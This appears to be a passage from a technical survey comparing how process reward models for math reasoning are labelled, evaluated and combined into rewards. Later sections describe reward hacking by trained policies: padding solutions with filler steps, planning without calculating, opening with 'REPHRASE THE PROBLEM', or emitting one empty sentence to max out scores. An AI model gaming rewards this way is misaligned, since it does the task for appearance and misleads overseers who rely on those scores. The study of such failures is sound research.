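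The ProcessBench ranking is more secure than the best-of-8 ranking, because the models' ProcessBench scores are 16.4 points apart and their best-of-8 scores only 1.0 point apart. More than two thirds of that 1.0 point comes from one test set, Minerva Math, where the rollout-trained model scored 41.9% and the human-trained model 37.1%. Minerva Math has 272 problems, so the difference is 13 problems. The rollout-trained model led by an average of about 0.4 points across the other six sets, though the human-trained model was slightly ahead on one of them, OlympiadBench.

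The order of the ProcessBench averages in the table above holds only on harder problems. On GSM8K, the rollout-trained model had the highest F1, at 74.0%, compared with 68.2% for the model trained on human labels and 60.9% for the one trained on the judge's labels.

### What kinds of mistakes each model makes

The component scores are more informative than the averages. In each cell below, the first number is the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM located the first error, and the second is the share of error-free solutions that it accepted.

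| Problem set | Rollout labels | Judge labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.3% / 91.2% | 44.0% / 99.0% | 53.1% / 95.3% |
| MATH | 35.2% / 71.9% | 33.5% / 94.8% | 48.0% / 90.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 12.7% / 41.3% | 24.7% / 97.1% | 35.7% / 87.3% |
| Omni-MATH | 12.1% / 54.4% | 22.3% / 95.4% | 29.8% / 86.3% |

The rollout-trained PRM changes most with problem difficulty. Its training labels mostly agree with step correctness on grade-school problems, but on Olympiad problems they mark many sound steps as wrong, so the PRM learns to give low scores to difficult but correct work.

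Longer solutions make this worse, because one false alarm is enough to reject a whole solution. The PRM rejected 59% of sound OlympiadBench solutions, which average 8.7 steps. If false alarms were independent, that would imply a rate of about 10% per step. The same calculation for GSM8K, with 5.1 steps per solution, gives about 2% per step. So length explains only part of the drop, and the PRM is also more likely to raise a false alarm at each step on OlympiadBench.

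Rejecting so many solutions did not help the PRM find errors. It located the error in only 12.7% of flawed OlympiadBench solutions. If it flagged flawed solutions at least as often as sound ones, it flagged at least 59% of the flawed ones, so it marked the wrong step in at least 46%. Rollout labels would be expected to cause such errors because they place some errors too early and others too late.

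Not every PRM trained on rollout labels is too strict. The one trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels was far too lenient, passing 93.8% of sound OlympiadBench solutions but locating only 7.4% of errors. The two datasets have different questions, solutions and completers, and it is unclear which of these caused the contrast. The label type alone therefore can't explain the other PRM's low pass rate of 41.3%.

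The judge-trained model is lenient in every set, passing at least 94.8% of sound solutions but missing most errors. Its judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, has the same tendency, and training seems to have strengthened it. When prompted directly on OlympiadBench, the judge located 38.7% of errors and passed 92.6% of sound solutions, while the PRM trained on its labels located 24.7% and passed 97.1%.

Averaging may explain part of this. If the judge rejects a certain kind of wrong step 40% of the time, the PRM's best estimate for such steps is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the PRM then accepts all of them. The comparison isn't exact, because the judge is about ten times larger than the PRM and its ProcessBench scores come from eight votes and a different prompt. A trained PRM can also improve on a judge. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* distils a language model's evaluations into a PRM and reports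 F1 scores 8 points above its judge baseline on GSM8K and 14 points above on OlympiadBench.

Human labels produced the best balance on the three harder sets. The labellers looked for mistakes in convincing solutions, and they marked a sound step as positive even if no model could have finished the problem from it. The human-trained model still rejected 12.7% of sound OlympiadBench solutions, possibly because the labelling guide treated steps that were hard to verify as bad. PRM800K also contains only MATH problems, so a valid Olympiad argument may be unlike the data the PRM was trained on.

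### Why best-of-8 rewards tolerance

Because best-of-N accuracy depends only on the final answer, a PRM gets full credit for choosing a flawed-process solution.

Suppose a policy writes two solutions to the tank problem. One cancels the digits and gets the right answer, 1/4. The other correctly calculates that 48 litres are missing and reduces 48/64 to 3/4, but wrongly concludes that the tank is 3/4 full. A PRM trained on human labels might give the cancellation a score of 0.1 but penalize the misreading only partly, giving it 0.4, and so select the wrong answer. A PRM trained on rollouts would probably give the cancellation a high score and select the right answer. The human-trained PRM would then get the lower best-of-2 score, even though it scored the cancellation more accurately.

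This can only happen if the policy writes solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. To check, Zhang and colleagues had annotators review a random sample of solutions with right answers from the policy they had used for best-of-8. The share containing a wrong step was 5.1% for GSM8K, 11.9% for MATH, 27.4% for OlympiadBench and 43.4% for Omni-MATH.

They then tested the PRMs on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but a wrong step. The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels identified the wrong step in 3.8% of them, compared with 22.2% for the team's own rollout labels, 26.2% for the judge's labels and 38.2% for human labels. These figures are averages over four problem sets, one of which, GSM8K, contributes only seven solutions. The difference is still large when all 521 solutions are pooled, with 3.6% for *Math-Shepherd* and 33.4% for human labels.

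A PRM might do badly on these solutions because it is bad at finding errors in general. Comparing its scores on them with its scores on flawed solutions that end in a wrong answer helps to test this. The wrong-answer figures in the table below are calculated from the PRMs' overall scores and the number of solutions of each kind.

| Problem set | *Math-Shepherd* labels, wrong answer | *Math-Shepherd* labels, right answer | Human labels, wrong answer | Human labels, right answer |
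|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 20.6% | 9.6% | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.4% | 4.3% | 37.0% | 31.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 5.4% | 1.2% | 30.6% | 28.2% |

The human-trained model found errors almost as often when the answer was right as when it was wrong. The *Math-Shepherd* model found them about half as often or less when the answer was right as when it was wrong. This fits the difference between the labels, since rollout labels tend to mark a step as correct if its mistake doesn't affect the answer. PRM800K contains few solutions that reach the right answer through flawed steps, but learning from mistakes that led to wrong answers seems to have been enough for the human-trained model to recognise many mistakes that didn't.

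Tolerating flawed processes can raise a reward model's best-of-N score, but it probably doesn't explain much of the reversal here. If it did, the human-trained model should fall further behind on benchmarks where flawed processes are more common. It trailed the rollout-trained model by 0.1 points on GSM8K and 0.7 on MATH, but led by 0.4 on OlympiadBench, where over a quarter of solutions with right answers had flawed processes. Its large deficit was on Minerva Math, where the team did not measure how often processes were flawed.

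The reversal also depends on how the step scores are combined. When the team used the lowest step score instead of the product, the judge-trained and human-trained models both reached 65.6% and the rollout-trained model fell to 64.1%. A single PRM can also do well on both tests. The one the team later released, trained on labels where the rollouts and the judge agreed, outscored the other 7-billion-parameter PRMs on both, with 73.5% on ProcessBench and 67.6% in best-of-8.

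### When the lowest score falls on the final step

Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs that PRMs respond mainly to the final answer. For each best-of-8 solution, they checked whether the lowest step score fell on the final step, which usually states the answer. The lowest step score alone determines a solution's rank under the minimum rule and has a large influence on it under the product rule.

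| PRM | Lowest score on final step |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with *Math-Shepherd* labels | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PRM800K labels | 26.8% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.2% |
| Original *Math-Shepherd* PRM | 44.5% |
| EurusPRM, stage 2 | 52.9% |
| EurusPRM, stage 1 | 54.6% |

The team concluded that some PRMs had shifted from scoring the process to scoring the outcome because developers had optimised them for best-of-N. The EurusPRM results fit this explanation well, since these models derive their step scores from an ORM trained on whole-solution labels.

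The label source alone doesn't explain the shares in the rest of the table, because the same *Math-Shepherd* labels gave 44.5% in the original PRM and 9.8% with the Qwen base model. A low share is also not evidence that a PRM checks the reasoning. The Qwen model detected only 3.8% of flawed processes, whereas the model trained on human labels, with a share of 26.8%, detected 38.2%.

The lowest score can also fall on the final step for good reasons. If a PRM estimated the chance of success perfectly, its score on the final step would be 0 for every wrong answer and 1 for every right one. The lowest score would then fall on the final step, sometimes in a tie, in exactly the solutions with wrong answers. That would be a large share here, since even a majority vote got about a third of the answers wrong. A PRM that estimates whether the whole prefix is sound would also tend to give its lowest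 score at the end, because each new step is another chance for a mistake. Reporting the share separately for right and wrong answers would be more informative.

### How much of the difference comes from the labels

The comparison between rollouts and the judge is the best-controlled part of the study because both labelled the same solutions, but it tested only one completer family and one judge. A stronger completer could have raised or lowered the 40.1% from rollout labels. Much better judges now exist, so the 46.5% from judge labels is a poor guide to what such labels can achieve today.

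The advantage of human labels is less certain, because PRM800K also has different problems and solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately selected convincing wrong solutions, and a judge might have produced a better PRM if it had labelled solutions chosen the same way.

Such differences can matter a lot, even when the kind of label and the base model are the same. The models trained on the two sets of rollout labels have mean F1 scores of 28.9% and 40.1%. This gap of 11.2 points is larger than the 10.0 points between the model trained on the judge's labels and the one trained on human labels.

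*The Weakest Link Tells It All* offers further evidence that PRM800K's solutions are valuable in themselves. It trained a PRM on a balanced selection of them, with only one label per solution, and reached a mean F1 of 64.3% on ProcessBench, compared with the 56.5% that Zhang and colleagues got from the human step labels. Replacing 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones labelled as correct lowered F1 only to 62.0%.

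The training method differs, and the base model may too, so the result is not a direct comparison of labels. Many PRM800K solutions also stop at the first mistake. If the balanced selection kept them that way, a single label of 0 would nearly reveal where the error was, because the error would always be in the last step.

The training method can matter as much as the labels. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the same base model and the *Math-Shepherd* solutions, but replaced the rollout labels by labelling every step 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. These labels are cruder, yet the resulting PRM reached a mean F1 of 53.0%, compared with 28.9% for a PRM trained on the same data with rollout labels.

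FreePRM's loss is designed for unreliable labels. For each step, the model outputs three probabilities that add up to 1, for "right", "wrong" and an uncertain category called the buffer. When the label is 1, the loss for the step is

−log( p(right) + β × p(buffer) )

where β is randomly set to 1 or 0, with a probability of p(buffer) of being 1. When the label is 0, p(wrong) takes the place of p(right). The model can thus avoid some of the penalty on a doubtful step by raising its buffer probability. The last step has no buffer and gets extra weight, because its label is the most reliable.

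In an experiment with a fifth of the data, F1 was 28.5% with neither the random buffer nor the extra weight, 34.3% with the buffer alone, and 49.1% with both. This 20.6-point increase, with the same labels throughout, is larger than the 16.4-point gap between rollout and human labels in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. The good result also fits Uesato and colleagues' early finding that an ORM's step scores can agree better with human labels than with the outcome labels it learned from.

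The FreePRM experiments also suggest that results from a single training run can be unstable. F1 was 49.1% with 20% of the data, 41.7% with 40%, 44.3% with 60%, 46.4% with 80% and 53.0% with all of it. Zhang and colleagues report one score for each PRM, so some of the 6.4-point gap between their PRMs trained on rollout labels and on judge labels could be due to chance.

Another concern is the benchmark, ProcessBench. Eight of the nine researchers behind the comparison also built it, and most of its solutions come from the same Qwen family as the PRMs, including about 72% of those in the two Olympiad-level sets. If this overlap favoured any labels, it would probably be those on Qwen solutions, so it is unlikely to explain why the human labels did best. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, warns against using the same family of judges for both training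 and final evaluation. The comparison avoids this problem because human experts, rather than the judge, labelled the benchmark.

ProcessBench tests PRMs on step correctness, which rollout labels don't measure. A PRM's F1 also depends on the threshold below which a step counts as wrong. With a lower threshold, the rollout-trained model would have passed more error-free Olympiad solutions but missed more errors. The single published F1 doesn't show how much this would have narrowed the gap.

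### Later results

Ding and colleagues got a contrary result with the same base model. They corrected rollout labels for noise and trained on them, using 7,500 questions from the MATH training set, which is also the main source of PRM800K's problems. With 197,000 examples, their PRM reached a mean F1 of 59.1% on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5% for the PRM trained on human labels.

This lead came from the easier problems. The PRM trained on rollout labels had an F1 of 80.9% on GSM8K, compared with 68.2% for the one trained on human labels, but on the harder OlympiadBench it had 45.9%, compared with 50.7%. Better rollout labels therefore closed the average gap, but the PRM still passed only 47.8% of sound OlympiadBench solutions. Both training datasets draw on MATH, so a difference in training problems is less likely to explain this pattern.

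*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) also supports ranking ordinary rollout labels low. It replaces them with a reward designed to favour steps that move a model towards the correct answer. PRMs trained with this reward consistently did better on ProcessBench than PRMs trained on rollouts. The new reward still depends on the known answer, so the result doesn't show that a PRM needs human or judge labels to improve.

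Other results give the best-of-8 ranking less support. Ding and colleagues scored several PRMs on one shared set of solutions, using the lowest step score as each solution's score. Averaged over four test sets, the model trained on human labels reached 69.3%, the one trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels 68.3% and majority voting 68.7%. Unlike in the original comparison, the human-trained model scored higher than majority voting. Zhang and colleagues also compared *Math-Shepherd* and human labels in two other settings. With solutions from a 72-billion-parameter policy, *Math-Shepherd* labels reached 69.5% and human labels 69.4%. With best-of-64, they reached 54.9% and 55.2% respectively. Majority voting scored higher than both in each setting, and the two label sources differed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

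*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* recommends reporting step-level scores alongside final-answer accuracy because they measure different properties. It also lists ViLBench, a 2025 benchmark for evaluating PRMs on problems with images. The comparisons above all concern mathematics and related technical subjects, and the gap between label sources could differ in other fields.

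The answer format is one reason to expect a difference. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a completer that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time. With eight rollouts, at least one succeeds about 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸), so hard labels would mark most steps as correct regardless of the steps' content. A human or a judge who reads the steps would not be affected by lucky guesses in this way.

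## How step scores are combined, and why the label decides the rule

A PRM scores each step, but best-of-N needs one score per solution, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on the total reward a solution earns. Both need a rule for combining step scores. The appropriate rule depends on what those scores estimate, which depends on the labels used to train the PRM.

### Product, minimum or last score

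Nearly all the labels in PRM800K stop at the first mistake, so a PRM trained on them learns to score a step on the assumption that the earlier steps are sound. If rₜ is the chance that step t is sound given that the steps before it are, the chain rule of probability gives

P(all n steps sound) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Multiplying step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 gives a 68% chance that the whole solution is sound. The steps don't have to be independent, because each score is conditional on the earlier steps being correct. Scores trained on judge labels that stop at the first error can be multiplied in the same way.

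The minimum is a rougher rule for the same scores. A product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor, so the lowest step score is an upper limit on the chance that the solution is sound. The minimum ignores how many steps are doubtful, so it is 0.6 whether one step or five steps score 0.6, although the product of the five is only 0.08. But it also doesn't lower the score of a long solution just because the PRM scores every sound step slightly below 1. Twenty sound steps at 0.98 multiply to 0.67 and five multiply to 0.90, while the minimum is 0.98 for both.

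Neither the product nor the minimum suits scores that estimate V, the completer's chance of reaching the right answer. Suppose a PRM trained on rollout labels gives three steps 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. The product is 0.25 and the minimum 0.5, although success is certain after the last step. The first two scores were forecasts of the same outcome based on less of the solution, so the 1.0 replaces them. A rival solution with scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 has a product of 0.34 and a minimum of 0.6, so both rules would select it over a solution that is sure to be right.

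Zhang and colleagues also advise against multiplying success probabilities, because they say the estimates depend on each other. Multiplying is a problem because each V already covers everything that follows, so the product counts the same risks several times. Dependence alone would not rule it out, since the chain rule allows for dependence.

Multiplying step scores can also be wrong when the labels come from humans. Uesato and colleagues labelled whole prefixes, so a PRM trained on their labels estimates the chance that everything so far is sound. If each of three steps has a 0.9 chance of being sound given the earlier ones, the PRM's scores should be 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73. The last score is already the chance that the whole solution is sound, so multiplying all three would give 0.53, which is too low.

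| Labels | What a step score estimates | Rule that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Human or judge, stopping at the first error | chance that this step is sound, given that the earlier ones are | product, or minimum as a rougher version |
| Human, for the whole prefix | chance that every step so far is sound | last score |
| Rollouts, soft | chance that the completer reaches the right answer | last score |
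| Rollouts, hard | chance that at least one of K rollouts does | last score |

The last score is a poor choice when labels stop at the first error. In the tank problem, a PRM trained on such labels might score the three steps 0.98, 0.1 and 0.9. The third score would be high because "So the tank is 1/4 full" does follow from the line before it. The product is 0.09 and the minimum is 0.1, but the last score is 0.9.

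Zhang and colleagues tested all three rules in best-of-N selection. For PRMs trained on rollout labels, the last score did significantly better than the product or the minimum, but for PRMs trained on human or judge labels it did worse than either. In their comparison of label sources, the rollout-trained PRM had a small lead in best-of-8. They scored every solution there with the product, so its lead would probably have been larger with the last score.

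Selecting by the last score also loses most of what distinguishes a PRM from an ORM. With rollout labels, the last score mainly estimates whether the final answer is right, as an ORM's score does. The researchers acknowledge that this departs from the original purpose of a PRM.

### How adding up scores pays for length

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns to increase its return, the sum of the rewards it collects over a solution. The obvious way to use a PRM is to make its score for each step the reward for that step. If every step scores 0.9, a ten-step solution has a return of 9.0 and a four-step solution has a return of 3.6, so the policy can increase its return by writing more steps.

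The policy can collect a score again and again by adding true but useless steps, even if the PRM makes no mistakes. If the labels record correctness, each such step should get a high score. If they record the chance of success, it should get the same score as the step before it, because it leaves that chance unchanged.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, showed how severe this problem can be. Their PRM learned from hard rollout labels, with Qwen2-7B-Instruct writing eight rollouts per step. They used PPO to train a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on the PRM's scores plus a reward for a correct final answer. The correct answer had five times the weight of a PRM score, but a wrong solution could still earn more than a correct one if it had enough extra steps. For example, if every step scores 0.9, a correct solution in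 four steps earns 8.6 and a wrong one in ten steps earns 9.0.

The policy's solutions grew much longer and filled up with short, empty steps. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", each of which scored at least 0.96. Much later it was writing single words and an emoji as steps. The PRM gave these low scores, between 0.12 and 0.20, but any score above zero adds to the return, which reached 146.42 for this solution. Lower scores for filler would have slowed the growth, but only scores of zero or less would have stopped it.

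Dividing the total by the number of steps only partly stops the policy from gaining reward by adding steps. The average still rises when the policy adds steps that score above it, so filler can dilute a bad step. When Gao and colleagues repeated the last sentence of a correct solution enough times, the average reward rose above that of the original. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step didn't stop repetition from raising the reward either.

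### Paying for the change in the chance of success

A better repair for success probabilities is to pay for how much each step changes them. Write V₀ for the chance of success from the problem alone and Vₜ for the chance after step t. If step t earns Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁, the whole solution earns

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) = Vₙ − V₀

In the sum, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only V(end) − V(start) remains. A filler step adds nothing to the total, however often the policy repeats it, and no solution's total can exceed 1. The cancellation and the cap still hold when V is a PRM's imperfect estimate, but the policy can then gain reward by ending on text that the PRM scores too high.

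The same rule goes wrong with scores for step correctness. With the tank scores of 0.98, 0.1 and 0.9, the policy loses 0.88 for cancelling the digits and gains 0.80 for the next line, which is sound in itself, so the net penalty for the mistake is only 0.08.

Gao and colleagues proposed two fixes of their own. Clip sets a threshold η and gives a reward of min(rₜ − η, 0), so a step that scores above the threshold gets zero and a step below it gets a negative reward. Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one, whereas rewarding the change in V subtracts the previous step's. The last step gets no PRM reward, and the step before it keeps its full score. With scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 before the last step, the rewards are −0.2, −0.2 and 0.9. These add up to 0.5, the first step's score, and the rewards from the second step onward add up to 0.7, the second step's score. Delta therefore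 credits each step with its own raw score, without adding the scores of later steps.

The table compares these rules on an invented solution that starts from V₀ = 0.3 and has four steps, scored 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The longer version adds six filler steps, each scored 0.9.

| Reward from the PRM | Four steps | With six filler steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| Average score | 0.70 | 0.82 |
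| Change in V | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Clip, with η = 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Delta | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the experiments, Clip and Delta removed the damage but brought little further improvement. The next table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on MATH when it always chooses the most likely next token and when it samples.

| Training reward | Likeliest token | Sampling |
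|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Right answer only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Right answer and raw PRM scores | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Right answer and Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Right answer and Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Right answer, Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The raw-score figures come from the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy fell badly in later passes. Across Gao and colleagues' six models, adding the PRM with both repairs changed MATH accuracy with greedy decoding by between −0.4 and +0.9 points compared with the answer reward alone. Accuracy with sampling rose for all six, by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

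### What the minimum rewards

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness when summing scores from a PRM trained on human labels from PRM800K. Their PRM gives negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong, so adding filler doesn't automatically raise the total. The policy instead learned to write the kind of step that scores well. In one nine-step training example, three planning steps came before six solving steps. Adding up the scores from each step onwards gave the planning steps returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and gave all six solving steps negative returns. One solving step scored 0.90 but had a return of −0.17 because of mistakes after it. Training on such returns makes planning more likely and solving less likely.

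The resulting policies planned without calculating. One policy, asked to evaluate a trigonometric sum, wrote seven steps about which identities to use and never put in a number. Most people would accept such steps as correct, so the high scores aren't due to labeling errors.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. If step w has the lowest score, every step up to and including w has that score as its return, and every later step has a return of 0. Scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 give returns of 0.2, 0.2 and 0. To fit this into ordinary training code, they multiply each score by a weight and then add as usual:

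rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

Lower scores get larger weights, and a small T gives nearly all the weight to the lowest score. With the paper's setting of T = 0.1, the weighted sum of the three scores above is 0.202. Ten steps that each score 0.9 get equal weights, so their weighted sum is 0.9, the same as for four such steps.

When a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, a high-scoring step can't make up for a low-scoring one, and an extra step can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. This suits human labels because it rewards a solution for having no bad step. It would make less sense for success probabilities, because a solution scored 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0 would get the same reward as one scored 0.5 throughout, and the policy would gain nothing by resolving a difficulty.

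With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy, training on the sum collapsed at the 25th update. By the 80th, the average score on five mathematics tests had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. Training on the minimum remained stable for more than 200 updates, and it took about 30% as many updates as training with an answer-only reward to reach the same accuracy.

Final accuracy doesn't show a clear advantage for the PRM, though. The reported average for training on the PRM alone is 49.3%, but the five test scores actually average 48.3%, the same as for training on answers alone. Combining the PRM with answer checks on a tenth of the problems averaged 53.3%, but nearly all of the gain comes from AMC23, a test of 40 problems. On the other four tests, all three policies average between 45.3% and 46.0%.

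The policy can also exploit the minimum. An extra step can lower a solution's score but never raise it, so training favours solutions with as few steps as possible. When the PRM was the only reward, training broke down at the 270th update as the policy moved towards empty or irrelevant replies. An earlier version, which subtracted an average score per step from the reward, penalised solutions with more steps. The policy learned to leave out the blank lines that the program used to divide a solution into steps, so the whole solution counted as one step.

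Taking the minimum step score also doesn't penalize repetition, provided each repeated line scores well. In a run that doubled the weight of the PRM's rewards, long and highly repetitive solutions with right answers began to appear at update 361, and training collapsed four updates later. Cheng and colleagues say that their PRM missed such repetition because its training data contained no examples of it.

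Adding up raw scores failed in both studies, with rollout labels in one and human labels in the other. Neither study tested whether each repair needs its own kind of label. Gao and colleagues tried rewarding changes with rollout labels only, Cheng and colleagues tried the minimum with human labels only, and neither tried the other's repair. The case for matching the reward to the label therefore rests mainly on what the scores mean, with support from the best-of-N test.

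### Progress under a separate prover

Setlur and colleagues make the strongest case for success labels. They argue that a step should be rewarded for progress, meaning how much it raises the chance of success, rather than mainly for being correct. This is because the aim is to reach right answers, and a policy may have to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps before it finds one.

Their argument starts with a search choosing between two partial solutions. The first has a 0.60 chance of success, and its next step lowers this to 0.55. The second has a 0.30 chance, and its next step raises this to 0.50. A search that keeps the higher value, 0.55, keeps the step that lowered the chance of success. The raw value mixes the quality of the step with the quality of what came before it, while the change in value isolates the step's contribution.

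In reinforcement learning, however, the telescoping sum loses information about individual steps. The changes from step t onwards add up to Vₙ − Vₜ₋₁. Vₙ is 1 or 0 after the final answer, and Vₜ₋₁ was fixed before the policy wrote step t, so with exact values the sum adds no information about step t beyond whether the answer was right. Setlur and colleagues therefore credit each step only with its own change. If V is the policy's own chance of success, even this has no advantage over rewarding only right answers, because the average update is the same.

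So they measure progress under a different model, which they call the prover. If Vₜ is the policy's chance of success after step t and Uₜ is the prover's, the step's credit is

Vₜ + α(Uₜ − Uₜ₋₁)

where α sets the weight of progress. The outcome of the solution stands in for Vₜ during training, and a PRM trained on rollouts estimates the prover's part.

The prover has to meet two conditions. It must separate the steps that the policy might write, succeeding much more often after some than after others, and it must not disagree too strongly with the policy about which steps help. The paper proves that the improvement from one small update is at least proportional to

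Var(Aᵘ) + E(Aᵘ × Aᵖ)

where Aᵘ is the change in the prover's chance of success, Aᵖ is the change in the policy's, and both the variance and the average run over the steps the policy might write. The proof assumes exact values and an idealised policy.

Suppose the policy is equally likely to write step A or step B, and its own chance of success is 0.06 after A and 0.04 after B. A prover that succeeds with probability 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B has changes of +0.3 and −0.3, so the expression equals 0.09 + 0.003 = 0.093. For a prover that nearly always succeeds, with probability 0.99 after A and 0.97 after B, the expression equals only 0.0002. A useful prover doesn't have to be stronger than the policy. In search with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma policy, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than using the 27-billion-parameter model as its own prover.

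The results were good for 2024. In reinforcement learning on MATH problems with 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma policies, adding progress rewards to outcome rewards raised accuracy by about 7 points, and the smaller policy reached its outcome-only accuracy about six times faster. The 2-billion-parameter prover was the best choice for both policies, although both soon outperformed it. In guided search, the method was more than 8 points more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM.

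When the reward was the prover's raw chance of success, Uₜ, instead of the change in that chance, the policy learned to open every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and got stuck there without learning to solve the problems. The phrase doesn't change the prover's chance of success, so it receives the full value of Uₜ under the raw reward and nothing under the progress reward.

That raw reward is very close to Delta, which credits a step with its raw score plus the reward for a right answer. Delta trained without trouble, and the weights may explain the difference in results. Gao and colleagues gave the PRM one fifth the weight of a right answer, whereas Setlur and colleagues gave progress three to five times the weight of the outcome in their main runs. Gao and colleagues also used a penalty a hundred times larger for moving away from the original model. Neither study tested these explanations.

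Rewarding progress can reward unsound reasoning. Suppose a policy checks three small cases, guesses a general formula and states it as proved. If the formula is right, the prover's chance of success might jump from 0.2 to 0.95, giving the step a reward of 0.75 before weighting. A careful proof of the same formula would earn no more, and its early steps might earn nothing if the prover couldn't yet use them. Setlur and colleagues measured only final answers and didn't compare their method with a PRM trained on human labels, so their results don't show how often the policy reasoned this way. There is evidence for the risk in Uesato and colleagues' work, which found flawed reasoning behind right answers more often in an answer-trained policy than in one trained by imitation.

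## Exploitation of process reward models by search and training

A PRM that scores nearly all ordinary solutions correctly can still fail badly once a program starts choosing solutions by their scores.

### How selection magnifies a rare error

Suppose that a policy's solutions to some problem fall into three groups:

| Kind of solution | Share | PRM score |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20% | 0.90 |
| Flawed, with a low score | 79% | 0.20 |
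| Flawed, but overrated | 1% | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 0.5, this PRM classifies 99% of the solutions correctly. Best-of-N selects a sound solution only if the pool contains at least one sound solution and no overrated one. The chance that N samples include no overrated solution is 0.99^N, and the chance that they are all low-scoring is 0.79^N, so

P(selected solution is sound) = 0.99^N − 0.79^N

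| N | Selected solution is sound | Average score of selected solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.35 |
| 8 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 14 | 83% | 0.88 |
| 64 | 53% | 0.93 |
| 256 | 8% | 0.96 |

Selection helps until N reaches 14. After that, quality falls while the average score keeps rising, so anyone watching only the score would think a larger N was still helping.

The turning point depends on how rare the overrated solutions are. If they made up one solution in 10,000 instead of one in 100, best-of-256 would select a sound solution 97% of the time, and that rate would stay above one half until N reached about 6,900. How high the overrated solutions score also matters. If they scored 0.85, just below the sound ones, best-of-N would pick one only when the pool had no sound solution. ProcessBench applies a threshold to each step, so it would count 0.85 and 0.97 as the same mistake.

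Reinforcement learning can go further, because it changes the shares themselves. A common version maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The ideal solution to this problem multiplies the original probability of each solution by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, the ratio of overrated to sound solutions becomes

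(0.01 / 0.20) × exp(0.07 / β)

About 91% of the policy's solutions are sound with β = 0.1, compared with 38% with β = 0.02 and only 2% with β = 0.01. Training normally stops well short of this ideal, but it moves in the same direction.

Real PRMs have been more robust to search than this example might suggest. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* used a PRM to select the best of up to 256 solutions per problem (best-of-N). For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 14.6% with one sample to 31.7% with 256. Larger policies gained less over a majority vote, and one form of guided search lowered their accuracy. Best-of-N performance did not collapse, at least when measured by final answers.

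### What each kind of label should lead an optimiser to

If a PRM reproduces its labels, the way those labels are defined suggests which solutions it will score too highly. Experiments have only partly tested these predictions.

When a process reward model is trained on rollout labels, an optimiser should find prefixes that look promising, such as a confident plan, a line that resembles ones from which the completer often succeeded, or a mistake that the completer usually repaired. An empty opening should get a low score on a hard problem, because the completer seldom succeeds from there.

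When a process reward model is trained on labels for step correctness, an optimiser should find steps that contain no claims, such as "Let us look at this carefully", because they contain no errors on any problem. A solution made up of such steps has no wrong step but does not reach an answer.

Judge labels are also meant to record correctness, so PRMs trained on them should be exploitable in the same way. An optimiser should also find persuasive wording, because a PRM trained on labels from a judge that accepts well-presented mistakes learns to accept them too. Human labellers can also be persuaded, so this effect should differ only in degree between judge and human labels.

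### Training on PRM scores alone

Tiwari and colleagues ran the kind of test needed to check these predictions, using two open PRMs. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on the 2024 problems from AIME, a hard American school math competition, with the PRM's score as the only reward. Their algorithm, GRPO, samples several solutions to a problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

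| | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| What a score means, according to Tiwari and colleagues | chance of success | whether the step is the first error |
| Combining rule | last score | minimum |
| Reward during training | from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | 1.0 within 100 updates |
| Accuracy during training | near zero, with a peak of 3–4% | fell to 0% |
| What the policy learned to write | elaborate but flawed reasoning | one empty opening sentence |

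With the Qwen PRM, the policy ended up answering every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mistake, and under the minimum rule a further step could lower the score but not raise it.

With the Skywork PRM, the policy kept writing mathematics, so the researchers tested whether the higher scores came from its wording. They took its solutions to the 2025 AIME problems and had another model rephrase them without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the original policy and 0.641 for the trained one, but only 0.472 for the trained policy's solutions after rephrasing. The share of the gain that disappeared is

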